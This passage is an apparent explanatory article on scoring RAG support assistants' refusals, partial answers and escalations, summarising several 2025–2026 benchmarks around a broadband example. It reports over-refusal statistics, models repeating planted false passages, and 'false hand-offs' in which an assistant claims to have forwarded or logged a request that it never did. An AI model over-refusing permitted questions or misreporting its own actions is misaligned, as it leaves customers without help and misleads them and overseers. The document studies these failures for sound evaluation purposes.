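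Safety refusals need their own label. Suppose a parent asks the broadband assistant how to kill the connection to a child's tablet at night, and an article on parental controls explains how. If the model declines because it mistakes the question for a threat, the customer gets no answer, just as with an over-refusal, but the operator cannot fix this by improving the search or rewording rule 5. Safety refusals distort the score more when the context is insufficient, because a judge that treats all refusals alike will credit the model with noticing a gap it may not have noticed.

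### Why a lucky guess counts as wrong

Suppose the search returns nothing about Spain and the assistant says that the router will work there. The answer may well be right, but Zhao and colleagues count even a correct guess as an error if the context is insufficient and the model doesn't say so.

The rule exists partly because the customer can't tell a lucky guess from a grounded answer. Crediting guesses also rewards assistants that never refuse. If 40 of the 100 questions with insufficient context were yes-or-no questions, an assistant that always answered would get about 20 of them right by chance. Counting those as successes would raise its balanced accuracy from 50% to 60%, even though it never recognised that the context was insufficient.

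The rule seems too strict for a general assistant, whose users may also want answers from outside the context. Joren and colleagues count correct answers from memory as correct. Zhao and colleagues let the model offer its best guess if it also warns that the evidence is lacking, and they score only the warning. The hedged reply about Spain would pass under their rule. It would fail under the rule for search agents in *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which counts a reply as a hallucination if it expresses uncertainty but still answers the question. The stricter rule suits the broadband company, which told its assistant to answer only from the articles.

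### RefusalBench

Testing refusals on questions that were always unanswerable leaves some doubt about why a model failed. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with questions that models can answer and introduces one of six kinds of flaw into the question or its passages.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The question asks for "the bat's weight", and the context mentions an animal and a baseball bat |
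| Contradiction | The context gives revenue as both $10 million and $12 million |
| Missing information | The question asks who runs the company, and the context only describes its products |
| False premise | The question asks why the company's Mars division failed, but it has no such division |
| Granularity mismatch | The question asks for the average salary of fifty employees, and the context gives two salaries |
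| Epistemic mismatch | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, and the context gives their dimensions |

Each flaw comes in three intensities. At low intensity, a competent model should resolve the difficulty and answer. At medium intensity the model should refuse, and at high intensity the flaw is severe, often a logical paradox. For example, suppose one article gives a broadband equipment fee as £50 and another gives it as £40. If the second article is marked as expired, the assistant should answer £50. If nothing shows which fee is correct, it should refuse.

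For each of the 18 combinations of the six flaws and three intensities, the researchers wrote about ten instructions for altering a question or passage, 176 in all. Four language models applied the instructions, and an altered item entered the test only if all four approved it. The researchers required unanimity because the models were poor judges individually. Nova Pro, an Amazon model, approved all of its own single-document items, and agreement between pairs of models was weak (an average kappa of 0.19).

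This process produced two tests. RefusalBench-NQ has 1,600 items, each with a single Wikipedia passage, and RefusalBench-GaRAGe has 1,506 items, each with ten passages. Both were built from 100 questions that leading models had handled correctly before the alterations. A human expert checked 180 items from each test and accepted 93.1% of the NQ items and 88.3% of the GaRAGe items, so roughly one in nine GaRAGe items may be faulty.

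The models received a list of refusal codes, one for each flaw and one for anything else, and had to reply with either an answer or a code alone. This makes refusals much easier to recognise than they are in ordinary prose. The researchers tested more than 30 models, all from 2025 or earlier and since superseded. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy on single-document items, at 73.0%, but scored 36.1% on multi-document items, where DeepSeek-R1 was best at 47.4%.

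These headline figures mix two skills, refusing when necessary and giving the right code, because a refusal counts as correct only if its code is also right. A model that notices a contradiction but reports missing information gets no credit. Other figures from the study help separate the two skills. Claude models missed about 11% of the necessary refusals on single-document items, and the approximate values for Claude 4 Sonnet below are based on that rate.

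| Model | Refused when it should | Gave the right reason when it did | Refusal accuracy | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | About 89% | About 82% | 73.0% | 32–42% (range for Claude models) |
| GPT-4o | 95.7% | 54.1% | About 52% | 62.8% |

GPT-4o missed 4.3% of the necessary refusals, fewer than Claude 4 Sonnet, but its refusal accuracy is about 21 points lower because it often gave the wrong reason. If an assistant always refuses in the same words, as the broadband company's does, the operator can ignore the part of the score that depends on the reason. The reason is more useful to whoever maintains the articles, since a contradiction and a gap need different repairs.

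GPT-4o's low rate of missed refusals is less impressive given how often it over-refused. It refused 88.4% of the single-document items, which implies that about 78% of those items called for a refusal. On that mix, an assistant that always refused would have an F1 of about 0.88, compared with about 0.90 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy is about 66% if any attempt at an answerable item counts as a success. OpenAI's o4-mini over-refused less (17.8%) but missed more refusals (21.5%). Across the leading models, those that missed fewer refusals tended to over-refuse more (correlation −0.78).

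The answerable items all contain a subtle flaw designed to trigger a refusal, so the over-refusal figures do not apply to ordinary questions. GPT-4o would presumably refuse far fewer questions without such flaws.

Overlap between the codes may also explain some of the wrong reasons. The prompt defines a false premise as one that the context contradicts or does not support, but an unsupported premise could equally count as missing information. The researchers supply an order of priority for such cases, with missing information last. Models did not seem to follow it well, and used missing information as a catch-all. When missing information was the real flaw, they identified it 76–98% of the time, but the best result for granularity mismatches was 31.1%.

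Neither larger model size nor extra reasoning reliably improved refusal accuracy. Letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason for up to 4,096 tokens raised its accuracy by less than one point. OLMo-2, an open model, had higher refusal accuracy at every size after further training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies than after training on example replies alone.

### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

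Few of these tests show what happens when a passage is fluent, relevant and wrong. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (August 2026), Setiawan gave three small models the same questions, drawn from two public sets, under four conditions. Every context had five passages.

| Condition | Passages | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Five that contain the evidence, with repeats | Answer |
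| Degraded | Three that contain it and two distractors | Answer |
| Missing | Five distractors | Refuse |
| Misleading | One with a false answer swapped in, and four distractors | Refuse |

The study compared five ways of getting Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to abstain. The questions stay the same, so any change in the refusal rate comes from the passages. One misleading passage, for example, replaces the singer Tami Lynn's name with Anne Archer.

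| Method | Answered, misleading context | Answered, supportive context |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the context | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| The same, but abstain if the context is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Reason about sufficiency first, then decide | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstain if the answer conflicts with one from memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the answer from memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

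When the evidence was missing, no model given the plain instruction to abstain answered more than 1% of the questions. With a misleading passage, the models answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted falsehood. On one question set, Llama 3.1 8B went from answering none to answering 74.3%. The instruction makes abstaining depend on whether the context contains enough information to answer, and a passage with a false answer contains enough. Reasoning first therefore makes little difference.

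The last two methods caught more falsehoods but lost many good answers. To measure this loss, Setiawan took the questions that each model had answered correctly from supportive passages under the plain instruction, and counted how many the model now refused. Models refused 49.8% of these questions under the first memory check and 31.0% under the second. Counting only questions that a model can answer is a sensible refinement of the over-refusal rate, because refusing a question it would have got wrong doesn't lose a good answer.

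Neither check would help the broadband company much, because both fall back on the context when the model has no confident answer of its own, and a model is unlikely to know the company's fees. On one set of questions, 95% of which Phi-4-mini could not answer from memory, the checks barely changed its results. It is also unclear from the study how larger models would behave, and 13% of a sample of the altered passages contained clumsy swaps. Still, a good score on missing evidence doesn't show that the assistant will notice a wrong article.

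### Agents that search in several steps

Some assistants search repeatedly before answering, which gives them more chances to abandon a correct refusal. In *HopRefusalBench*, also from August 2026, Xie, Sun and colleagues tested ten models on 889 unanswerable questions that take two to five steps of reasoning. Each question has a false premise, concerns something nobody knows, or leaves out necessary information. The flaw can come at the start, middle or end of the reasoning.

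One question asks which country will host the 2050 edition of the competition that Cuba first entered in 1900. An agent can work out that this is the Olympics, but nobody knows the 2050 host. A reply counts as correct if it identifies this flaw, whether by refusing, asking for clarification or qualifying the answer. The researchers tested each model without search and then with up to eight Wikipedia searches.

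| Model | Correct, no search | Correct, with search | Answered anyway, with search | Ran out of searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4% | 42.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% | 26.8% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 25.2% | 72.7% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.6% | 17.0% | 35.1% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4% | 16.2% | 26.1% | 54.8% |

The last column covers cases where the agent uses all its searches and returns nothing, an outcome that the four-way table lacks. In these cases the agent has neither invented an answer nor refused. If the scorer counted them as refusals, Qwen3.6-27B would appear to refuse more than 70% of the questions and look like the safest model in the table. Customers would find it the least helpful, because more than half of their questions would get no reply.

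Search made nine of the ten models worse. It overturned 20–67% of the correct refusals models had made without it and turned only 4–17% of their other replies into correct ones. One question presupposed that Bo Jackson, an American athlete who retired in the 1990s, still plays for a team. Kimi-K2.5 pointed out the mistake when it had no search tool. With one, it found that Jackson was an ambassador for the Chicago White Sox, treated this as playing for them, and answered the question.

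Models handled flaws at the end of a chain better than flaws at the start or in the middle. They did worst on underspecified questions, where the best model got 11.6% right. When they refused, they gave the right reason 85–98% of the time, compared with 54.1% for GPT-4o in *RefusalBench*. The models are newer, but the format probably explains part of the difference, since here they could describe the flaw in their own words instead of choosing among overlapping codes.

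Every question in the test is unanswerable, so the test doesn't measure over-refusal. The models had no system prompt and no instruction to refuse, unlike most company assistants. The judge, GLM-5.1, was one of the ten models tested, though it agreed with a human reviewer on 87.2% of 86 replies.

Thakur and colleagues measure the effects of the first search and of further searches separately, and they include answerable questions. Compared with no retrieval, a single search significantly raised the rate of correct abstention in 38 of 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Allowing up to two more searches lowered that rate in 30 of the 40, while average accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. On questions like these, extra searches reduce correct abstentions far more than they increase correct answers.

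An explicit instruction can make a model refuse some unanswerable questions it would otherwise try to answer, but it also has a drawback. In *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3.2, working as a search agent, a fixed hint on how to handle unanswerable questions.

| Test set | Hint | Acceptable replies, unanswerable | Accuracy, answerable | Joint score |
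|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | No | 19.5% | 51.0% | 41.6 |
| KUQ | Yes | 60.7% | 44.7% | 49.5 |
| UAQFact | No | 65.3% | 64.3% | 64.6 |
| UAQFact | Yes | 87.0% | 51.2% | 61.9 |

The joint score uses the same 0.7 and 0.3 weights as UAEval4RAG. The hint raised this score on one set and lowered it on the other, where the agent already handled most unanswerable questions well and had more good answers to lose. Before adopting an instruction to refuse, a team should therefore test it on its own questions.

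### Results from late 2026

The newest models usually refuse when the evidence is plainly absent. *SAGE-QA* (November 2026) used 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, an older test in which each question comes with one passage. Leading models answered 8.5–11.3% of the unanswerable questions, while open models without further training for the task answered 28.9–51.1%. The study also gives a small example of how a total score can hide a trade-off. Gemini matched the reference answer on 283 more answerable questions than Claude, but also answered 138 more unanswerable ones. Its overall lead of 145 questions, or 1.45 points, would shrink or disappear if answering an unanswerable question were penalized more than failing to answer an answerable one.

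Over-refusal now looks like the bigger problem for some models. In *EarthRecord* (2026), also from November, agents used satellite images to answer questions about changes in land use, and could always choose "insufficient evidence". This was the right choice for 12 questions, which each model attempted three times. The last column of the table covers answerable questions that required the agent to recognise something.

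| Model | Correct refusals, out of 36 | Over-refusals on recognition questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 0.0% |

The first four models score almost the same on correct refusals, but GPT-6 Astra refused about nine times as many answerable recognition questions as Claude Opus 5.5. This task is very different from customer support, and the refusal rate depends heavily on the type of question. Astra refused under 1% of the questions it could answer by calculation.

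*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (October 2026) directly tests whether refusals depend on the answer being available. Eight models took 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science twice, once with the correct option and once without it, and could abstain both times. Abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63% with the correct option present, and rose by an average of only 5 percentage points when it was removed. Since this difference equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, the average balanced accuracy was about 52.5%, hardly better than the 50% a model would get by always or never abstaining. The options were not retrieved passages, so the result doesn't show how these models would do with a company's articles. But an operator can easily copy the paired design by running each test question with and without the right article in the context and comparing the refusal rates.

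In *EarthRecord*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol typically refused recognition questions after two or three tool calls, mostly without viewing an image. When they answered, they typically made five to ten calls. This suggests that if an assistant can choose which documents to open, a refusal logged before it has opened any is a good candidate for human review.

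## Scoring answers when the context covers only part of the question

Customers often ask several things at once, and the context may cover only some of them. Suppose a broadband customer asks, "Can I still cancel after ten days, will I be charged if I keep the router, and how much?" The cancellation article covers the first two parts with a 14-day limit and a warning that a fee may apply, but it doesn't give the amount.

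A single label for the whole question must be either "refuse" or "answer". This context would be insufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition, which points to "refuse". The table shows how three replies score under each label.

| Reply | Expected response: refuse | Expected response: answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, ten days is within the 14-day limit. A fee may apply if you keep the router. Our articles do not give the amount." | Missed refusal | Answer |
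| "Yes, ten days is within the 14-day limit. A fee may apply if you keep the router. The fee is £50." | Missed refusal | Answer |
| "Our articles do not cover that." | Correct refusal | Over-refusal |

Neither label separates the first reply, the best one, from the second, which invents the £50. The "refuse" label even favours the third, which withholds two answers the customer could have had. A groundedness check would catch the invented £50 but not the withheld answers. The scorer needs to judge each part of the question separately to catch both.

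### Six verdicts

Vahid Mohammadi's *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a pilot study from November 2026, gives an LLM judge the reference material, the question, a list of the question's parts, and the reply. The judge chooses one of six verdicts for each part.

| Verdict | Does the context cover the part? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | "A fee may apply if you keep the router." |
| Answer plus claim | Yes | "A fee will apply if you keep the router." |
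| Unnecessary withhold | Yes | "I cannot tell you whether there is a fee." |
| Correct withhold | No | "Our articles do not give the amount." |
| Unsupported claim | No | "The fee is £50." |
| Safety refusal | Either | "I cannot help anyone keep property that is not theirs." |

Mohammadi calls the last verdict simply "refusal" and does not count it as withholding.

The judge also needs a definition of a claim. A hedged claim still counts, so "I don't know, but it is usually about £50" is an unsupported claim. Advice counts only if it states a fact. "Check your contract for the amount" passes, but "check your contract, which sets the fee at £50" does not. A paraphrase is acceptable if it keeps the meaning. Dropping a qualifier, or changing "may" to "will" or "most" to "all", makes the claim unsupported.

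If an answer says nothing about a part of the question that the context doesn't cover, it is scored as correctly withholding on that part. That is reasonable if the aim is to find invented claims, but the broadband company's fifth rule requires the assistant to admit that it lacks the information and offer a human. The company's compliance check should therefore look for answers that skip the uncovered parts.

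The verdicts produce four rates, all of which leave out safety refusals:

- unsupported-claim rate = uncovered parts with a claim ÷ uncovered parts
- answer-plus-claim rate = covered parts answered with an addition ÷ covered parts
- unnecessary-withhold rate = covered parts not answered ÷ covered parts
- boundary accuracy = (correct answers + correct withholds) ÷ all parts

Suppose the assistant states the 14-day limit correctly, tells the customer that a fee "will" apply, and says it doesn't have the amount. Its unsupported-claim rate is 0%, its answer-plus-claim rate is 50%, and its boundary accuracy is 67%.

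### The pilot

Mohammadi wrote five three-part questions about UK immigration, international education and software. Each question came with six alternative packages of reference material, each of which covered one, two or all three parts. This made 30 cases, with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones.

The partial packages were meant to tempt a reader into an unsupported conclusion about a part of the question that the context doesn't cover. One package explains that visa holders pay a health surcharge and that their family members have the same entitlement to NHS care, but not what the surcharge pays for. A careless reader would conclude that care is free for the whole family.

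The pilot tested two small models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Each model answered every case five times with no guidance on how to use the material, then five more times with a short instruction to answer only from the material and point out any part of the question it did not cover. Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged the answers.

| Rate | Haiku, no instruction | Haiku, instructed | Llama, no instruction | Llama, instructed |
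|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Answer plus claim | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Unnecessary withhold | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |
| Boundary accuracy | 54% | 99% | 44% | 87% |

Without the instruction, both models did poorly even by a very low standard. An assistant that answered every covered part correctly and guessed at every uncovered part would have a boundary accuracy of 50 ÷ 90, or 56%, and one that never answered would have 44%.

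Giving safety refusals a separate verdict also affects the rate. After Mohammadi set these refusals aside, 178 uncovered parts remained, and Llama made claims on 161 of them, or 90%. If the refusals had counted as correct withholds, the rate would have been 161 ÷ 200, or 81%.

The instruction made Llama withhold some answers that the material contained. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* reports a similar problem. Given good passages, its three models dropped 378 answers under the plain instruction to abstain, and 46% of those had been correct.

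Haiku's 0% failure rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 25 of the 30 cases have an uncovered part, and no failures in 25 cases is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11% on similar cases. One person wrote all the cases, and none requires combining two pieces of material, a task that might have been harder for Haiku. The results also don't show how larger models would behave.

### When "may" becomes "will"

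Once the models had the instruction, they rarely added new facts. Most of the remaining failures were answers that overstated the material, often by reducing it to a yes or no.

| Material | Answer |
|---|---|
| Many job sites prohibit bots | No |
| A lawful basis, such as consent or a contract | You need explicit consent |
| Most programmes require a score of 6.5 | The score needed is 6.5 |

An applicant who believes the third answer might not apply to a programme that would accept a lower score. A reader is also less likely to suspect this kind of error than an invented figure, because 6.5 appears in the source.

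Models do the same when asked only to reword a sentence. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. A judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each original with its rewrite, both unlabeled, and chose the one that expressed more certainty. It made each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as ties. Certainty changed in 37.5% to 64% of the plain paraphrases of scientific findings, depending on the model. Across the rewriting tasks, most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

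Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. If software summarises the articles before the model answers, the judge should compare the answer with the original articles. Otherwise, a "may" that the summary changed to "will" would pass as supported.

The side-by-side comparison could also help score RAG answers by comparing each claim with its source sentence. Belem and colleagues validated it only for pairs that express the same claim, so the scorer would first have to match each claim to its source. Human ratings are also an unreliable standard, since agreement among the study's 129 annotators was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge matched the consensus more closely than the average annotator did. A company can avoid some of these disagreements by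 listing the qualifiers that matter in its own terms, such as "may", "up to" and "if".

### Hand labels and a second judge

Mohammadi checked the judge by labelling three random samples of ten replies, or 30 parts each, without seeing its verdicts. The rubric changed after each of the first two rounds.

| Round | Rubric | Parts agreed, out of 30 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No verdict for added claims | 28 | 0.89 |
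| 2 | "Answer plus claim" added | 18 | 0.45 |
| 3 | Boundary rules added, Haiku as judge | 20 | 0.52 |
| 3 | The same, Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge | 22 | 0.61 |

Agreement was high in the first round because the task was easier. Both disagreements in that round were over answers that added an extra claim, which the rubric did not yet define as a category. The second round added a verdict for these answers, so the judge and the labeller had to make a much finer distinction. Of the twelve disagreements in that round, five were the labeller's mistakes, three were added claims that the judge missed, and four were borderline.

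The samples are too small to show that the boundary rules helped, and the third sample came from the instructed models, whose errors are subtler. Mohammadi wrote the rubric and was the only labeller. A second labeller might have disagreed with both Mohammadi and the judge.

Mohammadi then had Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, score all the pilot's replies again.

| Replies | Boundary accuracy, Haiku judge | Boundary accuracy, Sonnet judge | Answer plus claim, Haiku judge | Answer plus claim, Sonnet judge |
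|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, no instruction | 54% | 30% | 25% | 56% |
| Llama, no instruction | 44% | 32% | 26% | 41% |
| Haiku, instructed | 99% | 90% | 2% | 17% |
| Llama, instructed | 87% | 81% | 8% | 19% |

Without the instruction, Haiku led Llama by 10 points under the first judge (95% interval 1 to 19). Under the second judge, Haiku trailed by 2 points (interval from 11 behind to 8 ahead), so neither model was clearly ahead. With the instruction, Haiku led under both judges.

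Haiku may have favoured its own answers when judging, since the answer-plus-claim rate rose more for Haiku than for Llama under the second judge. But the rate rose for both models, which suggests that Haiku was mostly lenient with both. Both judges come from Anthropic, and a judge from another company might give a different result.

The pilot also tested RAGAS faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the context supports, on 20 of the hand-labelled replies. All 20 scored below 1, including the five that Mohammadi considered clean. Treating any score below 1 as a sign of an unsupported claim would therefore flag every reply, which is correct for only the 15 that contained one. The pilot's own judge was correct on 19 of the 20. No other cut-off for the RAGAS score separated the clean replies from the rest.

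RAGAS scored some answers incorrectly because it counted advice, arithmetic on supplied figures and statements such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported claims. When the context covers only part of a question, a good answer will usually admit that some information is missing. A team can still use the RAGAS formula if its judge excludes these admissions before counting claims, as Langfuse's prompt does.

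### Replies that decline and then answer

*MARO*, the study of Korean policy reports, sorts whole replies into clean refusals, hedges and answers. A hedge states that evidence is missing but still gives related or insufficient information. The researchers compared their system of five cooperating agents with a simple RAG system that refused with a fixed sentence. They also tested the five-agent system with a guard that replaced an answer with a refusal if a checking step found support for fewer than half of the answer's claims. These are the counts from the first of three runs, all with the model Qwen3-14B.

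| System | Unanswerable questions (10): refusal / hedge / answer | Answerable questions (90): refusal / hedge / answer |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents | 0 / 9 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 89 |
| Five agents with guard | 7 / 3 / 0 | 11 / 1 / 78 |
| Simple RAG | 10 / 0 / 0 | 18 / 0 / 72 |

With only two categories, the five-agent system's missed-refusal rate would be 10% if hedges counted as refusals and 100% if they counted as answers.

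A keyword script sorted the replies, counting one as a clean refusal if it contained the Korean for "cannot be confirmed" and was under 400 characters long. The script matched human verdicts on refusals in 67 of 80 cases, compared with 45 for an LLM judge, perhaps because some of the systems refused in fixed words. Nobody checked how accurately the script separated hedges from answers.

Even a reliable hedge category would mix good replies with bad ones. "A fee may apply, but our articles do not give the amount" and "Our articles do not give the amount, but it is usually £50" both acknowledge that the amount is missing and add some information. Verdicts on each part would pass the first reply and fail the second, because the £50 is unsupported. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) mentions a similar complaint that a check for "I don't know" in MTRAG, a test of RAG conversations, penalises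 hedged answers that are grounded.

Some of the simple system's over-refusals may also have been cases of partial coverage. In the first run, it refused 18 answerable questions. The search had found all of the annotated evidence passages for one of these questions and only some of them for seven others. For those seven, a partial answer might have served the reader better than a refusal.

### Degrees of evidence

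Labels for the context can also have more than two values. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Zhang and Wu's Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark (2026) grades evidence on five levels, including partial support from which a model can still infer the answer. Zhang and Wu found that models answer too readily when the evidence conflicts. *EviBench* also has five states: complete, missing but answerable, missing and insufficient, conflicting, and both missing and conflicting. The labels in both tests help explain why a model failed, but each test scores one answer per question, so a model gets no credit for the parts it got right.

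Partial evidence should sometimes count as no evidence. For questions that require several facts, *SURE-RAG* (2026) removes at least one necessary fact from the evidence and labels what remains "insufficient", the same label it gives to entirely irrelevant evidence. This is reasonable when the facts form a chain. In the earlier example of the Basic customer's router charge, knowing which router comes with the plan doesn't tell the customer any part of the price.

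Models can be overconfident when they have only some of the facts in a chain needed to answer a question. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) reports that with two of the three necessary facts, a model's average confidence was 0.71 but its success rate was only 0.06. A separate estimator, trained on examples with different amounts of evidence, gave 0.16, which is closer to the success rate. Mohammadi avoids chains by requiring the three parts of each question to depend on different knowledge.

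The scorer also has to decide how finely to divide a question. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) splits questions into smaller ones and has a judge decide whether the answer's claims and the retrieved passages cover each one. When "partial" was an option, the judge chose it for about 4–7% of the comparisons with claims and 11–17% of those with passages. Yes-or-no labels therefore lose more information about passages than about answers. Dividing the question further can help. For example, the broadband article partly covers "What will it cost me to keep the router?" If the scorer splits this into "Is there a fee?" and "How much is it?", the article covers the first question but not the second.

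## Scoring escalation to a human

The fifth broadband rule requires the assistant to offer a human when the articles do not cover a question. Escalation needs its own score because a compliance checklist can record whether the assistant made the offer, but not whether the customer needed a human or reached one.

### Three ways to decline

When the customer asks about using the router in Spain, the assistant can decline in at least three ways:

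- **Bare refusal:** "Our articles do not cover using the router abroad."
- **Refusal with a pointer:** the same sentence, then "Please call us on the number on your bill."
- **Hand-off:** the same sentence, then "I am passing you to a colleague now", and the software transfers the chat.

All three count as correct refusals, but which of them is the right reply depends on the system prompt.

| Instruction for uncovered questions | Bare refusal | Pointer | Hand-off |
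|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the gap | Pass | Pass | Fail: the operator did not agree to spend staff time |
| Admit the gap and give the support number | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Admit the gap and transfer the customer | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The broadband company's rule fits none of these rows exactly, because "offer a human" leaves the choice to the customer. The scorer therefore has to check one turn for the offer and, if the customer accepts, the next turn for the transfer. If the operator considers a phone number enough of an offer, the rubric should state this, because judges will otherwise disagree.

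Phone numbers also count as claims, and customers will probably dial them. A number that appears in neither the articles nor the system prompt is an unsupported addition.

### Was a hand-off warranted, and did it happen?

*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) turns written policies into small yes-or-no questions for a cheap model and combines the answers with ordinary code. Under one of its test policies, for customer support, a hand-off to a human is warranted once the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times. Rephrasing the request counts, and so does a complaint such as "that didn't work". A message that adds a new question, constraint or fact that changes the situation does not count.

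One version of their program asks two questions. The first, `p_warranted`, goes to the model with the whole conversation. The second, `p_escalated`, goes with only the assistant's last reply. The answer to the second is yes if the reply does one of the following:

- transfers the customer to a human
- opens a ticket for a human specialist
- tells the customer that a human will contact them
- gives a link that it describes as an immediate live chat with a human

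A phone number, an email address or a general support link does not count as escalation, because the customer still has to make contact. The code then passes the assistant if the two answers match. The table gives the number of test conversations of each kind.

| | Assistant escalated | Assistant did not escalate |
|---|---|---|
| **Warranted** | Correct (74) | Missed escalation (69) |
| **Not warranted** | Needless escalation (70) | Correct (73) |

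The four cells are nearly equal, so a judge that always passed the assistant would be right only 51% of the time. An operator can calculate error rates from these cells the same way as for refusals.

With the whole policy in a single prompt, GPT-5.4 nano judged correctly 56% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 69%. With SCOPE's programs, they reached 82% and 95%. Besides splitting the policy, SCOPE revises the wording of its questions against labelled examples. A method that only rewrote the single prompt brought Gemini 3.5 Flash to 86% but GPT-5.4 nano to 61%, so the split seems to matter more than the wording for small judges.

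Judging whether escalation was warranted is the harder of the two questions. In one example, a customer asks for a refund for a blender that has not arrived. The customer then reports that the tracking page now lists it as delivered and signed for, and then asks for the refund again. The second message changes the case from a late parcel to a disputed delivery, so it does not count as a repeated request, and the customer is one short of the number that warrants escalation. An early version of the program counted all three messages.

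The operator has to define when a hand-off is warranted. Under the policy in SCOPE, the question about Spain would not warrant a hand-off the first time, whereas the broadband company wants one offered straight away. Some operators leave the decision to code. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system in which a language model can propose a hand-off, but fixed rules decide on it using the state of the conversation, so that a single keyword does not trigger a transfer. For a system like this, the scorer should test the rules separately from the model.

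### False hand-offs

If the assistant tells a customer "I have forwarded your request to our technical team" when the software has forwarded nothing, it makes an unsupported claim about its own actions. This does more harm than a bare refusal, because the customer waits for the team to call instead of looking for help elsewhere.

Neither the help articles nor the transcript can show whether such a claim is true. `p_escalated` would count a false hand-off as an escalation, since any reply that promises contact from a human counts, whether or not anyone has arranged it. The blender conversation contains a similar risk. The assistant ends by telling the customer "I've logged your report about the missing blender", and the correct label for the conversation is a pass because escalation was not warranted. The label does not cover whether the assistant logged anything.

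To check the claim, the scorer needs the action log, the software's record of the tools the model called and what they returned.

| Reply announces a hand-off | Log contains a successful one | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Real hand-off |
| Yes | No | False hand-off |
| No | Yes | Unannounced transfer |
| No | No | No escalation |

The log has to record whether each attempted hand-off succeeded. If the ticketing system returned an error and the assistant still announced a hand-off, the announcement is false. The software should write this record, because a model can generate text that looks like a tool's response. For a promise such as "a colleague will call within 24 hours", the scorer has to check the log for the ticket and the articles or system prompt for the 24-hour timeframe.

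Many companies' logs are not good enough for this. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose a common format that records abstentions, escalations and hand-offs as separate events in a log that software can add to but not rewrite. They point out that in current systems a deliberate abstention can look the same as a timeout. The proposal is still a draft, but an operator can adopt the basic idea by giving each hand-off an identifier and having the scorer look it up.

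### When escalating is worth the cost

A rule like "offer a human if the articles do not cover it" settles the clear cases. In others, the assistant has some evidence and a fair chance of being right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for these cases from two costs. Let c_ℓ be the cost of escalating, mainly staff time, and c_w the larger cost of acting on a wrong answer. A right answer costs nothing. If the model has probability p of being right, then:

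expected cost of answering = (1 − p) × c_w

expected cost of escalating = c_ℓ

Escalating is cheaper when c_ℓ < (1 − p) × c_w. Rearranging gives the rule:

escalate if p < 1 − c_ℓ ÷ c_w

Suppose a call with the broadband company's staff costs £5 and a wrong answer costs £20 in refunds and complaints. The cost ratio is 4, and the threshold for answering is a 75% chance of being right (1 − 5 ÷ 20). At 70%, answering would cost £6 on average, so the assistant should escalate. At 80%, answering would cost £4, so it should answer. If a wrong answer cost ten times as much as a call, the threshold would be 90%.

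The rule works only if the model's estimate of p is accurate. A model that overestimates its accuracy by 10 percentage points will behave as if the threshold were 65%. At a true probability of 70% it will answer, at an average loss of £1 each time.

The rule also assumes that the human always resolves the case. If staff give a wrong answer with probability h, the expected cost of escalating is c_ℓ + h × c_w, and the threshold drops to 1 − c_ℓ ÷ c_w − h. If staff were wrong 5% of the time, the broadband threshold would be 70%.

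### The thresholds models use

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on five sets of recorded human decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, which of two films a viewer would rate higher, and whom people would save in a self-driving car dilemma. The researchers treated the last set as a side check and reported it separately.

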